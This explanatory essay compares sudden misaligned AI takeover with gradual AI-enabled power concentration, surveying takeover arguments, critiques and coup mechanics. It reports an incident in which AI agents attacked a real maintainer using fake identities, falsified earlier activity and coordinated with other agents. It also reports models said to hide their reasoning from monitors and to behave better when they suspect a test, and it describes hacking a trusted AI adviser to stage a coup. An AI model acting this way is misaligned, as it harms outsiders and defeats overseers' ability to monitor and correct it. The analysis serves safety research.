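# Sudden AI takeover and gradual concentration of power: how the two dangers are compared

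## The two pathways and where they overlap

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could deprive most people of their say over the future, but writers on AI safety disagree about how. Some fear a sudden takeover, in which AI systems with the wrong goals become more capable than people and seize control. Others expect AI to do what it is told, and fear that a few people will use it to gain lasting power through coups, surveillance or military dominance. A third worry, known as gradual disempowerment, is that people will lose influence without anyone planning it, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The comparison matters in practice because governments, companies and charities have limited staff and money to spend on these dangers, and a safeguard against one may reduce or worsen another.

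### Basic terms

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. For instance, a company might train a system to write working software but get one that makes the tests pass whether or not the software works. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems seize control of society against human wishes to pursue their own goals. If such systems already ran much of a country's army, banks and power grid, they could use that control to stop anyone from shutting them down.

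Power concentration means that AI gives a small group of people power over everyone else that no one can check. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) divides the extreme form into three parts: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A company that only grows very rich from AI would not meet this definition. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described a case that might. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help pick the candidates. Nobody has a job, voters back whoever offers the best handouts, and a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

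An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, describes decades of scientific and technological development happening in years or months. An early form of this feedback is already under way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

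Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecasting model, takeoff starts when AI can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Some simulated intelligence explosions then reach superintelligence within months of AI making human researchers obsolete. Others stall and need more computing power to continue. The outcome depends largely on whether AI gets better at choosing research directions faster than good ideas become harder to find. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at 30 percent, and in under three years at 60 percent. The group's scenario *AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff that fits into one calendar year, as *Grading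 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) notes.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could remove several weaknesses that dictatorships have had so far. A ruler with loyal AI systems no longer needs a coalition of officers and officials who might desert him. Workers in an automated economy have no labour to withhold. A self-reinforcing lead in AI keeps rival countries from catching up, and AI systems that carry the ruler's values can go on enforcing them after his death.

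### Speed, control and intent

Who takes power and how quickly they take it are separate questions, although the phrase "sudden takeover or gradual concentration" suggests that AI would take it fast and people slowly. Stead and Hobbs list human routes to power at every speed: a country or company may gradually build up its lead in AI, an intelligence explosion in one laboratory may widen the gap abruptly, and someone who hacks AI systems or seizes them by force gains their capabilities at once. AI systems could also come to run most of society through decades of ordinary delegation, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh would class as an accumulative risk rather than a decisive one.

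Hadshar's *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* (September 2025) classifies scenarios with a two-by-two diagram instead of by speed. One axis is whether AIs or humans end up with concentrated power. The other runs from power-seeking, where some actor deliberately pursues that result, to "emergent" dynamics, where it follows from the behaviour of many actors, none of whom is aiming at it. Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums and expects most real cases to be mixed. For example, a government that always follows its AI advisers would fall somewhere between human and AI rule, and she sees little use in drawing a strict line between the two.

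One commenter on the post argued that the axis should measure time rather than intent, because any system that survives has to seek power and the supposedly emergent cases are merely slower. Hadshar replied with examples of a slow, deliberate takeover and a fast, unintended loss of control. In the first, a cabal of politicians follows a ten-year plan to weaken a democracy, turn it into a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world. In the second, AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion arrives before any defence against it, and companies release it because their competitors would otherwise get there first. Most people could then lose the ability to act in their own interests within months, without anyone intending it. Her test is whether it helps to picture someone consciously trying to bring the outcome about. She concedes that speed and intent tend to go together, and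 that her notion of emergence is "woolly".

Four scenarios that recur in the debate fall on these axes as follows, with speed added for comparison.

| Scenario | Who ends up with power | Did anyone seek it? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden AI takeover | AI systems | Yes, the AI systems | Fast |
| Quick human coup | A small group of people | Yes, the plotters | Fast |
| Ten-year slide into dictatorship | A small group of people | Yes, the ruling faction | Slow |
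| Unplanned loss of influence | AI systems, the people who own them, or a mixture | No | Usually slow, but possibly a matter of months |

The slide into dictatorship thus belongs with the coup, although it takes as long as many versions of the unplanned loss. Grouping the dangers by whether somebody planned them makes sense if the aim is prevention. Auditors, courts and journalists can look for a plot and try to stop it, but if nobody is plotting, the remedy has to be changed incentives or an agreement among competitors. Speed still matters somewhat, because it determines how long everyone else has to notice and respond.

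Hadshar does not think it is obvious whether human or AI power concentration is worse, or whether emergent or deliberate concentration is worse. She invites people with strong opinions to make their case.

### Few hands, many hands or none

Hadshar acknowledges that her diagram assumes power ends up with a few actors, human or artificial, which need not happen. After a misaligned takeover or a gradual disempowerment, many actors might still share power, none of them human. She calls this a power shift. It could look like an economy of competing AI systems, with companies, rivalries and perhaps even a balance of power, in which people no longer have influence. She has no firm view on how likely a shift is compared with a concentration. The difference affects which remedies make sense. Breaking up monopolies, for example, would help against concentration but do little about a shift.

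People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report reserves the term "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition, which excludes an obedient AI serving a tyrant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which makes it a matter of degree and relative to a particular person or group. By this definition, the tyrant is in control but his subjects are not. People would also lose control if AI disrupted the food supply badly enough, even if it never came to command anything.

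### Shared causes

The two pathways have more in common than the contrast between them suggests. *Extreme power concentration* (2026), an overview of the field on the forum LessWrong, quotes a comparison by Tom Davidson, a colleague of Hadshar's who studies AI-enabled coups, in which small groups seize power illegitimately by relying on AI instead of human supporters. In both of his sequences, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. They differ only in why the AI does this and who benefits. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and power-seeking and acts for itself, while in a coup it acts for the small group that controls it.

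Hadshar, drawing on conversations with the researcher Nora Ammann, traces power concentration in general to the weakening of checks and balances. Some of these are formal, such as laws and elections. Others exist because money and armed force are spread among many people, or because citizens have access to information and often find truth more convincing than lies. AI could make some actors so capable that these checks fail, and the loss of one makes the rest easier to overcome. For example, a court ruling offers little protection against a group that commands the army and shapes the news.

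The scenarios in Hadshar's diagram can also contribute to one another. In the same discussion below her post, a commenter objected that gradual economic change makes power grabs more likely, since rulers who no longer depend on people's work have less reason to serve them. Hadshar answered that a coup could happen before this change. In her admittedly implausible example, a single company goes through a giant intelligence explosion and conquers the world with microscopic robots before the wider economy has changed. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that if those robots worked better with human managers, the company would have reason to bargain with people and share the proceeds. On this view, the danger comes from robots that make other people dispensable. Another participant observed that misaligned takeover has the same precondition, because AI cannot dispense with human workers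 while it depends on them to build its chips and robots. This exchange makes a good case for treating the end of the need for human labour as a common cause, even if a coup could happen first.

### What disempowerment can mean

All these scenarios involve some loss of power, but people can lose it in different senses. The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Domination is illegitimate power over others that can make them do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach also tells players what to do, but does not dominate them, because they consent and the instructions are for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendships and meaningful activity. Disenfranchisement, in Bales's usage, is humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the direction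 of civilisation.

Humanity could be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. For example, people might keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Under a human dictator, most people can be dominated without humanity being disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human still steers events. His term does not cover the say in decisions that ordinary citizens lose to a tyrant.

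Bales also examines the step from "AI gains power" to "people lose it", which many arguments take for granted. Illegitimate power over others always has a victim, but someone can gain the power to achieve things without harming anyone. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, may grow rich and leave everyone else better off. The standard reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. Because this reason concerns the power to achieve things, the argument still has to show why the AI's gain would be people's loss.

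Control over people could provide the connection, if AI systems wanted human labour or wanted to prevent human interference. This argument requires the AI to be in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to have a use for their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force must also work better for the AI than trade, which is doubtful if people could fight back with AI systems of their own.

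The other possible connection is competition for resources, which depends on the scope of the AI's goals and does not require such a zone. A stock-trading system whose goal is to give advice on one trade within the next minute needs few resources. If its goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, it can always use more resources, and with enough power it might take those that people need to live.

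The most radical outcomes therefore rest on many assumptions: that some AI systems pursue goals of very wide scope, that seeking power helps achieve those goals, and that people fail to make the goals compatible with human flourishing. They also assume that the systems far surpass people at the relevant tasks and outnumber them, and that people hand them substantial power. Bales does not claim that every assumption is necessary, or that all of them together would make disaster certain. He grants that the case is relatively strong under the assumptions of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on takeover, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

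Part of the list looks less speculative now than when he wrote in April 2024. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. But we can't tell from an AI's greater ability how far-reaching its goals will be, or whether force will serve it better than trade.

Deliberate power concentration by people needs fewer assumptions of this kind, since many people in history have had unbounded ambition. But *Extreme power concentration* assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, which it calls "a tall ask". A misaligned takeover requires that people fail to give some powerful AI the goals they intended, while a coup or dictatorship that relies on AI requires that somebody succeed. Both could happen, since one developer may fail where another succeeds.

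## The case for putting misaligned takeover first

Some researchers put misaligned takeover first because nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. On this view, a would-be dictator who built one would lose control of it like anyone else. The best-known defender of this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Its essay *The Problem* (2025) makes this argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both reviewed the essay, reach the same conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

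### From superintelligence to extinction

MIRI expects AI to pass through human-level ability quickly and keep improving. Within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, surpassed every human player after three days of training without seeing any human games. MIRI expects the same in other fields, for physical reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain. An intelligence explosion could make progress faster still.

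This part of the argument has gained support since MIRI published it. Mills (2026), in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, writes that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills adds that even Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

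Ability alone would not make AI dangerous, so MIRI also argues that a superintelligence would almost certainly pursue goals, meaning that it would persistently steer events towards some outcome. It could do this without feelings or desires, as the chess program Stockfish does when it never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plan as soon as a move blocks it. An AI running a company or a long research project would need the same persistence, because real-world plans keep going wrong. But a persistent system also has a reason to resist being switched off or given a new goal, since either would make it less likely to achieve its current one.

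Developers would then have to get the goal right, and MIRI thinks they are nowhere near being able to. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well. They do not write its goals into it directly, and they cannot tell what those goals are by inspecting the trained network. MIRI distinguishes between choosing a goal that would be safe in a very powerful system (outer alignment) and getting any chosen goal into the system at all (inner alignment). It considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because choosing a safe goal does not help developers who cannot reliably instil any goal.

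MIRI's main analogy here is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led people to leave more descendants, but people acquired stand-ins for that target, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. An AI might similarly acquire goals that match its training target only under training conditions. The analogy shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it would. Unlike natural selection, developers can watch, test and retrain what they are shaping.

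MIRI does not try to predict what the unintended goal would be, because it thinks power and resources would help with almost any goal. Bales found this step incomplete, because an AI could gain power and resources without people losing out. MIRI gives several reasons why they would lose out. People depend on land, sunlight, water and food, all of which an AI could put to other uses. They could also build a second superintelligence with different goals, which gives the first a motive to remove them. Even an AI with nothing to fear from people might kill them as a side effect, if its factories multiplied so fast that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months.

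MIRI argues that trade would not protect people from an AI for long. The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that even a partner who is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. But people stopped trading with horses after the car replaced them, and turned many of the horses into glue. Once an AI could use the resources that keep people alive to run more copies of itself, it would gain more by taking those resources than by paying for human work.

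To explain why people would lose such a conflict, MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal and never sleep. They would do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to avoid much of this delay by using simulations, as the designers of space probes do, and by working with very small machines or microorganisms, which they could test and multiply quickly.

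Engineers normally learn from failures of other dangerous technologies, but a serious failure of superintelligence could leave nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems would not settle whether a superintelligence is safe, because an AI that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can. A misaligned AI that understood its position would behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over. MIRI compares relying on such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know they are being watched.

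MIRI expects that if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, everyone will die, whether the builder is a democracy, a dictatorship or a company. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene forcefully and soon. MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until researchers know how to align it.

Critics have attacked several of these steps. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical results offered as proof that agents with many different goals will seek power. These include a 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If Thorstad is right, the claim about power has to rest on informal reasons such as MIRI's, which depend heavily on how capable the AI is and how much it wants.

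### Why a would-be ruler would die too

Joe Rogero shares MIRI's expectations and bases an argument about priorities on them. He wrote it as a dialogue, based on real conversations, between a worried questioner and a character named Joe. Rogero grants that AI already helps governments with surveillance and censorship, and that this will need attention whatever happens. But he disputes that a few technologists are likely to build a superintelligence and use it to rule forever. He thinks such an attempt would most likely kill the technologists along with everyone else.

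He starts with an AI that does exactly what its owner says. The owner, a technology billionaire, orders it to make Mars habitable. This takes an enormous amount of material, and the nearest large supply is the Earth, so the AI uses up the Earth. The owner could add a rule against that, or tell the AI to leave people enough to live comfortably. But somebody still has to decide how much is enough, and no list of instructions can settle every such question in advance, so at some point the AI has to use its judgement.

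The questioner then proposes an AI that follows what the owner means. Rogero replies that the AI would have to know how the owner weighs things he has never compared, such as whether he would cut down half of California's redwoods to reach Mars a few months earlier, or how much force the AI should use against people who try to stop it. The AI could ask him about every such choice, which would slow it down enormously, or it could build a detailed model of him and predict his answers. The model would also have to cover things he would object to only once he saw them.

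Even a perfect model would not settle what he wants, because his wishes conflict and change. He might give opposite answers to the same question depending on how the AI phrased it. He may have had better judgement ten years ago than he has now. If he gets drunk and orders the AI to forget the redwoods, an obedient system destroys something he will regret losing once he is sober. The AI also influences his wishes by talking to him, and an AI that only has to satisfy his orders has a reason to steer him towards easy ones. Rogero expects him to end up as a ruler in name only, effectively the AI's puppet.

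To avoid all this, the AI would have to care about what the owner would want on reflection, including what kind of person he would want to become. This is close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through, but applied to one man. Rogero thinks an AI that narrowly misses this target could still be disastrous, so he sees few outcomes between a superintelligence that is almost fully aligned and one that kills or hollows out its owner.

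Rogero accepts that fully solving alignment would make power concentration a real danger. Someone could then direct a superintelligence to carry out their own wishes, and a cruel person might do so. But he considers this problem more solvable, through governance, transparency and what people would have learned by solving alignment. He also considers it less pressing, because on most current paths nobody gets far enough with alignment to face it.

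### Whether obedience requires full alignment

Rogero's conclusion depends on a narrow gap between an AI that wrecks its owner's plans and one that understands him almost perfectly, and there are good reasons to doubt that the gap is so narrow.

A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that a stable dictatorship does not need superintelligence. Mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted secret police require weaker AI than a takeover that kills everyone. A ruler could have people check such systems and replace the ones that fail. A camera network that misidentifies one dissident in twenty is still useful to him. Rogero's argument barely applies to this case because he limits it to superintelligence.

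His examples also don't fully support his conclusion. The literal-minded AI that dismantles the Earth kills everyone, but the AI that fells the redwoods on a drunken order only disappoints its owner. To everyone living under him, this looks like ordinary tyranny by a careless ruler. Rogero treats the two as nearly the same failure because both destroy things the owner cares about, but they are very different for the rest of humanity. A would-be ruler needs a system that keeps him in power and carries out his main orders, and he can tolerate many mistakes about his deeper wishes.

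The ruler could also avoid giving sweeping orders. Human rulers seldom hand over a goal such as making Mars habitable without supervising the work. They set smaller tasks, read the plans and forbid some of the steps. Rogero answers that constant checking would make the AI far slower. A ruler racing against rivals with their own superintelligence would therefore be under pressure to let his AI act alone, though one who already had a long lead could accept the delay.

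However, checking stops working if the AI can mislead the person who checks. A ruler who cannot follow a plan has to trust the system that wrote it, so MIRI's worry about an AI that behaves well until it can take over applies to him as much as to anyone. Rogero's points about conflicting wishes also become more serious if the AI is supposed to keep ruling after the dictator dies, because he will not be there to correct it. Stead and Hobbs describe this arrangement as one of the routes to lock-in.

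The argument for putting alignment first is therefore strong when a ruler hands a superintelligence broad powers and cannot understand what it does, but weak when the ruler uses limited systems or takes power before superintelligence exists. How much it supports putting takeover first depends partly on how long AI is powerful but still controllable.

### How easy takeover would have to be

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related criticism of the case for takeover by asking when attempting one would be a rational choice for an AI. The AI would have to be able to make plans, act on them consistently and consider takeover among its options. It would also have to care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to take power and then use it. For example, an assistant that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes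 would have no reason to attempt a month-long takeover.

Even an AI that met all these conditions would still have to prefer takeover to its best peaceful option. Carlsmith lists five things that affect the choice: how much it values the peaceful option, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes the steps on the way (such as lying or killing), how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes a failed attempt. He treats the choice roughly as a comparison of expected values, which one can write as follows:

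pS + (1 − p)F > B

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, S is the value it places on success minus its dislike of the steps involved, F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of the best peaceful option. For illustration, suppose an AI values the peaceful option at 10, success at 12 and failure at 0. It would attempt a takeover only if it put its chance of success above about 83 percent. If it valued success at 1,000, a chance of just over 1 percent would be enough. So a cautious AI with modest goals and an AI with boundless ambition could make opposite choices in the same position.

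Carlsmith argues that the classic case, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, avoids these calculations by assuming that AI could take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes. If p, the probability of success, is close to 1, the possibility of failure barely affects the result, and even a slight preference for the world after takeover is enough to motivate an attempt. In an example of Bostrom's, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith notes that a 1 percent risk of being shut down and losing the paperclip would make this plan much less attractive.

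The number of routes to takeover matters because of what Carlsmith calls inhibitions. Developers might train an AI never to lie to people or kill them. If it had thousands of ways to take over, it could probably find one that its own definition of lying or killing does not cover. But if the only realistic ways involved deceiving its developers or hacking into data centres, a strong aversion to those acts might be enough to prevent a takeover. Carlsmith suggests that fairly imprecise training could produce such an aversion in some cases.

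This also weakens Rogero's argument. An AI that could not easily overpower its owner might serve him for years because it disliked deceiving him and had little to gain from a revolt, even if it did not understand what he would want on reflection. Such a system would be aligned well enough for a tyrant's purposes, though he would not have solved alignment well enough to trust a much stronger successor system.

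Carlsmith raises two further doubts about the classic arguments. They mostly assume a single superintelligence, and apply less directly to a world in which several AIs with different goals would have to cooperate and then share the gains. They also sometimes rely on the claim that most possible goals would lead to takeover. Following the researcher Ben Garfinkel, he compares this to arguing that a car will not work because most arrangements of its parts would not, even though car makers do not pick an arrangement at random. MIRI would answer that developers have no comparable control over an AI's goals, which Carlsmith regards as an open question that experiments could help answer.

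He acknowledges that the situation would be "extremely scary" if some AIs really could take over easily and by many routes. He hopes that before then, AIs too weak to be sure of a successful takeover could help with alignment research, computer security and other preparations for stronger systems. Someone who replied to his post was more pessimistic, expecting an unaligned AI to place almost no value on any peaceful option that people could offer, and to propose plans that looked harmless while slowly improving its own position.

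Another reply questioned whether an AI would benefit from takeover even if it were easy. In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI could instead earn money lawfully and buy whatever it wanted, including an enormous number of paperclips. War destroys resources and can fail, and other AIs would have reason to resist. Barnett added that people already live among powerful strangers who do not share their values but seldom try to conquer them. However, the classic case concerns an agent that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, as existing powers still do. A third participant objected that an AI might not need violence, since it could spread an ideology that made people submit willingly, or lobby for laws that let its factories boil the oceans. Barnett conceded that his argument does not cover a peaceful handover of control, which resembles gradual disempowerment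 more than conquest.

### The July 2026 incident

Until recently, most of this debate had to rely on analogies and thought experiments. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that AI agents had attacked real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of the test, in which seven models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

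In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

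AISI had contributed to the problem by deliberately connecting the agents to the internet and switching off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but the agents behaved the same way in some runs where the instructions were correct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's actions affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

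Mythos 5 had referred to the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue.

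Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person. In another experiment, they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other models in the comparison also attacked in cases where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm someone.

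Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's reasoning as "motivated". For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was fake because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these mistakes than less capable models from the same company, so a simple lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether sound or not, but they consider their evidence for this indirect.

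They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs in which it did not, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
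| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rate for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because a more capable system might have overcome the obstacles.

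These findings support MIRI's claim that training does not reliably set an AI's goals. Mythos 5 could describe what was wrong with the attack but carried it out anyway, which is consistent with MIRI's warning that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. The incident also fits the claim that a persistent system will treat people as obstacles. AISI noted that the agent used deception as a means of completing the task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

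There is much less support for the claim that AI will seek lasting power. As far as anyone can tell, the model was trying to finish a task that people had given it, and it showed no sign of pursuing control for later use. In a separate assessment from September 2026, Anthropic described similar behaviour in other incidents as biased reasoning and "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task. Such recklessness is dangerous, but the incident is not evidence of a long horizon or a preference for the world after takeover, which are both among Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover attempt.

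The circumstances also limit how far the result applies to ordinary use. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets after AISI had given them internet access and removed the filters. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that commentators had lumped together several incidents with different causes, and that the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. Their point about containment is fair, but it doesn't explain why the model kept attacking after it had evidence that its target was a real person.

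Newer Anthropic models did much better in the simulations, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot confirm that the improvement shows developers can find and fix such faults by trial and error. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its behaviour may not match what it would do in a real task. The researchers also caution that they studied only cybersecurity and relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning. If good behaviour in tests may only mean that a model has recognised the test, then MIRI's objection to testing already applies to some extent to systems well short of superintelligence.

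### Fears inside the companies

Staff at the leading companies have reported similar problems with unreleased models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* likewise reported that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee.

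Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One researcher who works on the systems told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing safety methods would fail. This is MIRI's argument in brief.

Mills's article is hard to weigh as evidence because it does not name its sources and contains no test results that outsiders could check. People who are worried may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But employees see models that nobody else can examine, and the companies did not deny there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own detriment.

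Some people involved propose keeping the most capable models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a misaligned system could do damage from within the company that built it. The proposal would also leave very few people in control of the most powerful AI.

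## The case that a small group could seize power with AI

If AI does obey the people who control it, those people could use it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters.

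The argument concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning strategy and persuading people, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and factory workers. No such AI existed when Davidson and his co-authors published their report in April 2025, but many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within 5 or 10 years. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such an AI, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. Each copy would work almost five times as many hours a year as an American employee.

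### Why coups need people

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some of which needed very few troops. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. Groups this small cannot defeat an army, so they succeed only if almost no one else in the security forces resists.

Singh (2014), in *Seizing power*, draws on interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide to describe a military coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Soldiers don't want to fight their own countrymen, and joining the losing side is very dangerous. Each soldier therefore supports the side he expects most others to support, even if he dislikes it.

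Suppose an officer prefers the government and gains 2 points from supporting it, but gains 10 points from ending up on the winning side. He will still join the plotters if he thinks their chance of winning is above 60 percent. An army can settle into a state where everyone obeys the government because they expect everyone else to, or one where everyone obeys the plotters for the same reason.

Plotters try to move the army from one state to the other by changing what soldiers expect. They seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. If no one does, the claim becomes believable and may then come true.

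A government's defenders can use the same method. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts Singh's example of the Soviet Union in 1991, where the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that troops were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey them and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

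Orbach finds the theory useful but thinks Singh relies too heavily on Ghana and underrates ideology and civilians. When junior officers revolted in Japan in 1936, some undecided commanders considered joining them until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters occupied a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. On either view, plotters depend on how many other people respond.

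Forethought argues that AI could remove this dependence. A military robot would obey whomever its developers trained it to obey, regardless of which side seemed likely to win. Davidson told AXRP that controlling 10 percent of the robots could be enough for a coup if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

AI could also change what the remaining human soldiers expect. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take advice from the same AI system. A few officers hack it to tell everyone at once that the military supports a coup and that the coup has already succeeded. The message would serve the same purpose as a radio broadcast, but it would come from a source the officers already trust.

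Fixed loyalties could also protect a government. Human soldiers sometimes change sides because of a false announcement, but robots that followed only lawful orders would not. The danger of an automated army depends on whom it obeys and who can tamper with it.

### Loyalty and access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make coups much easier: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

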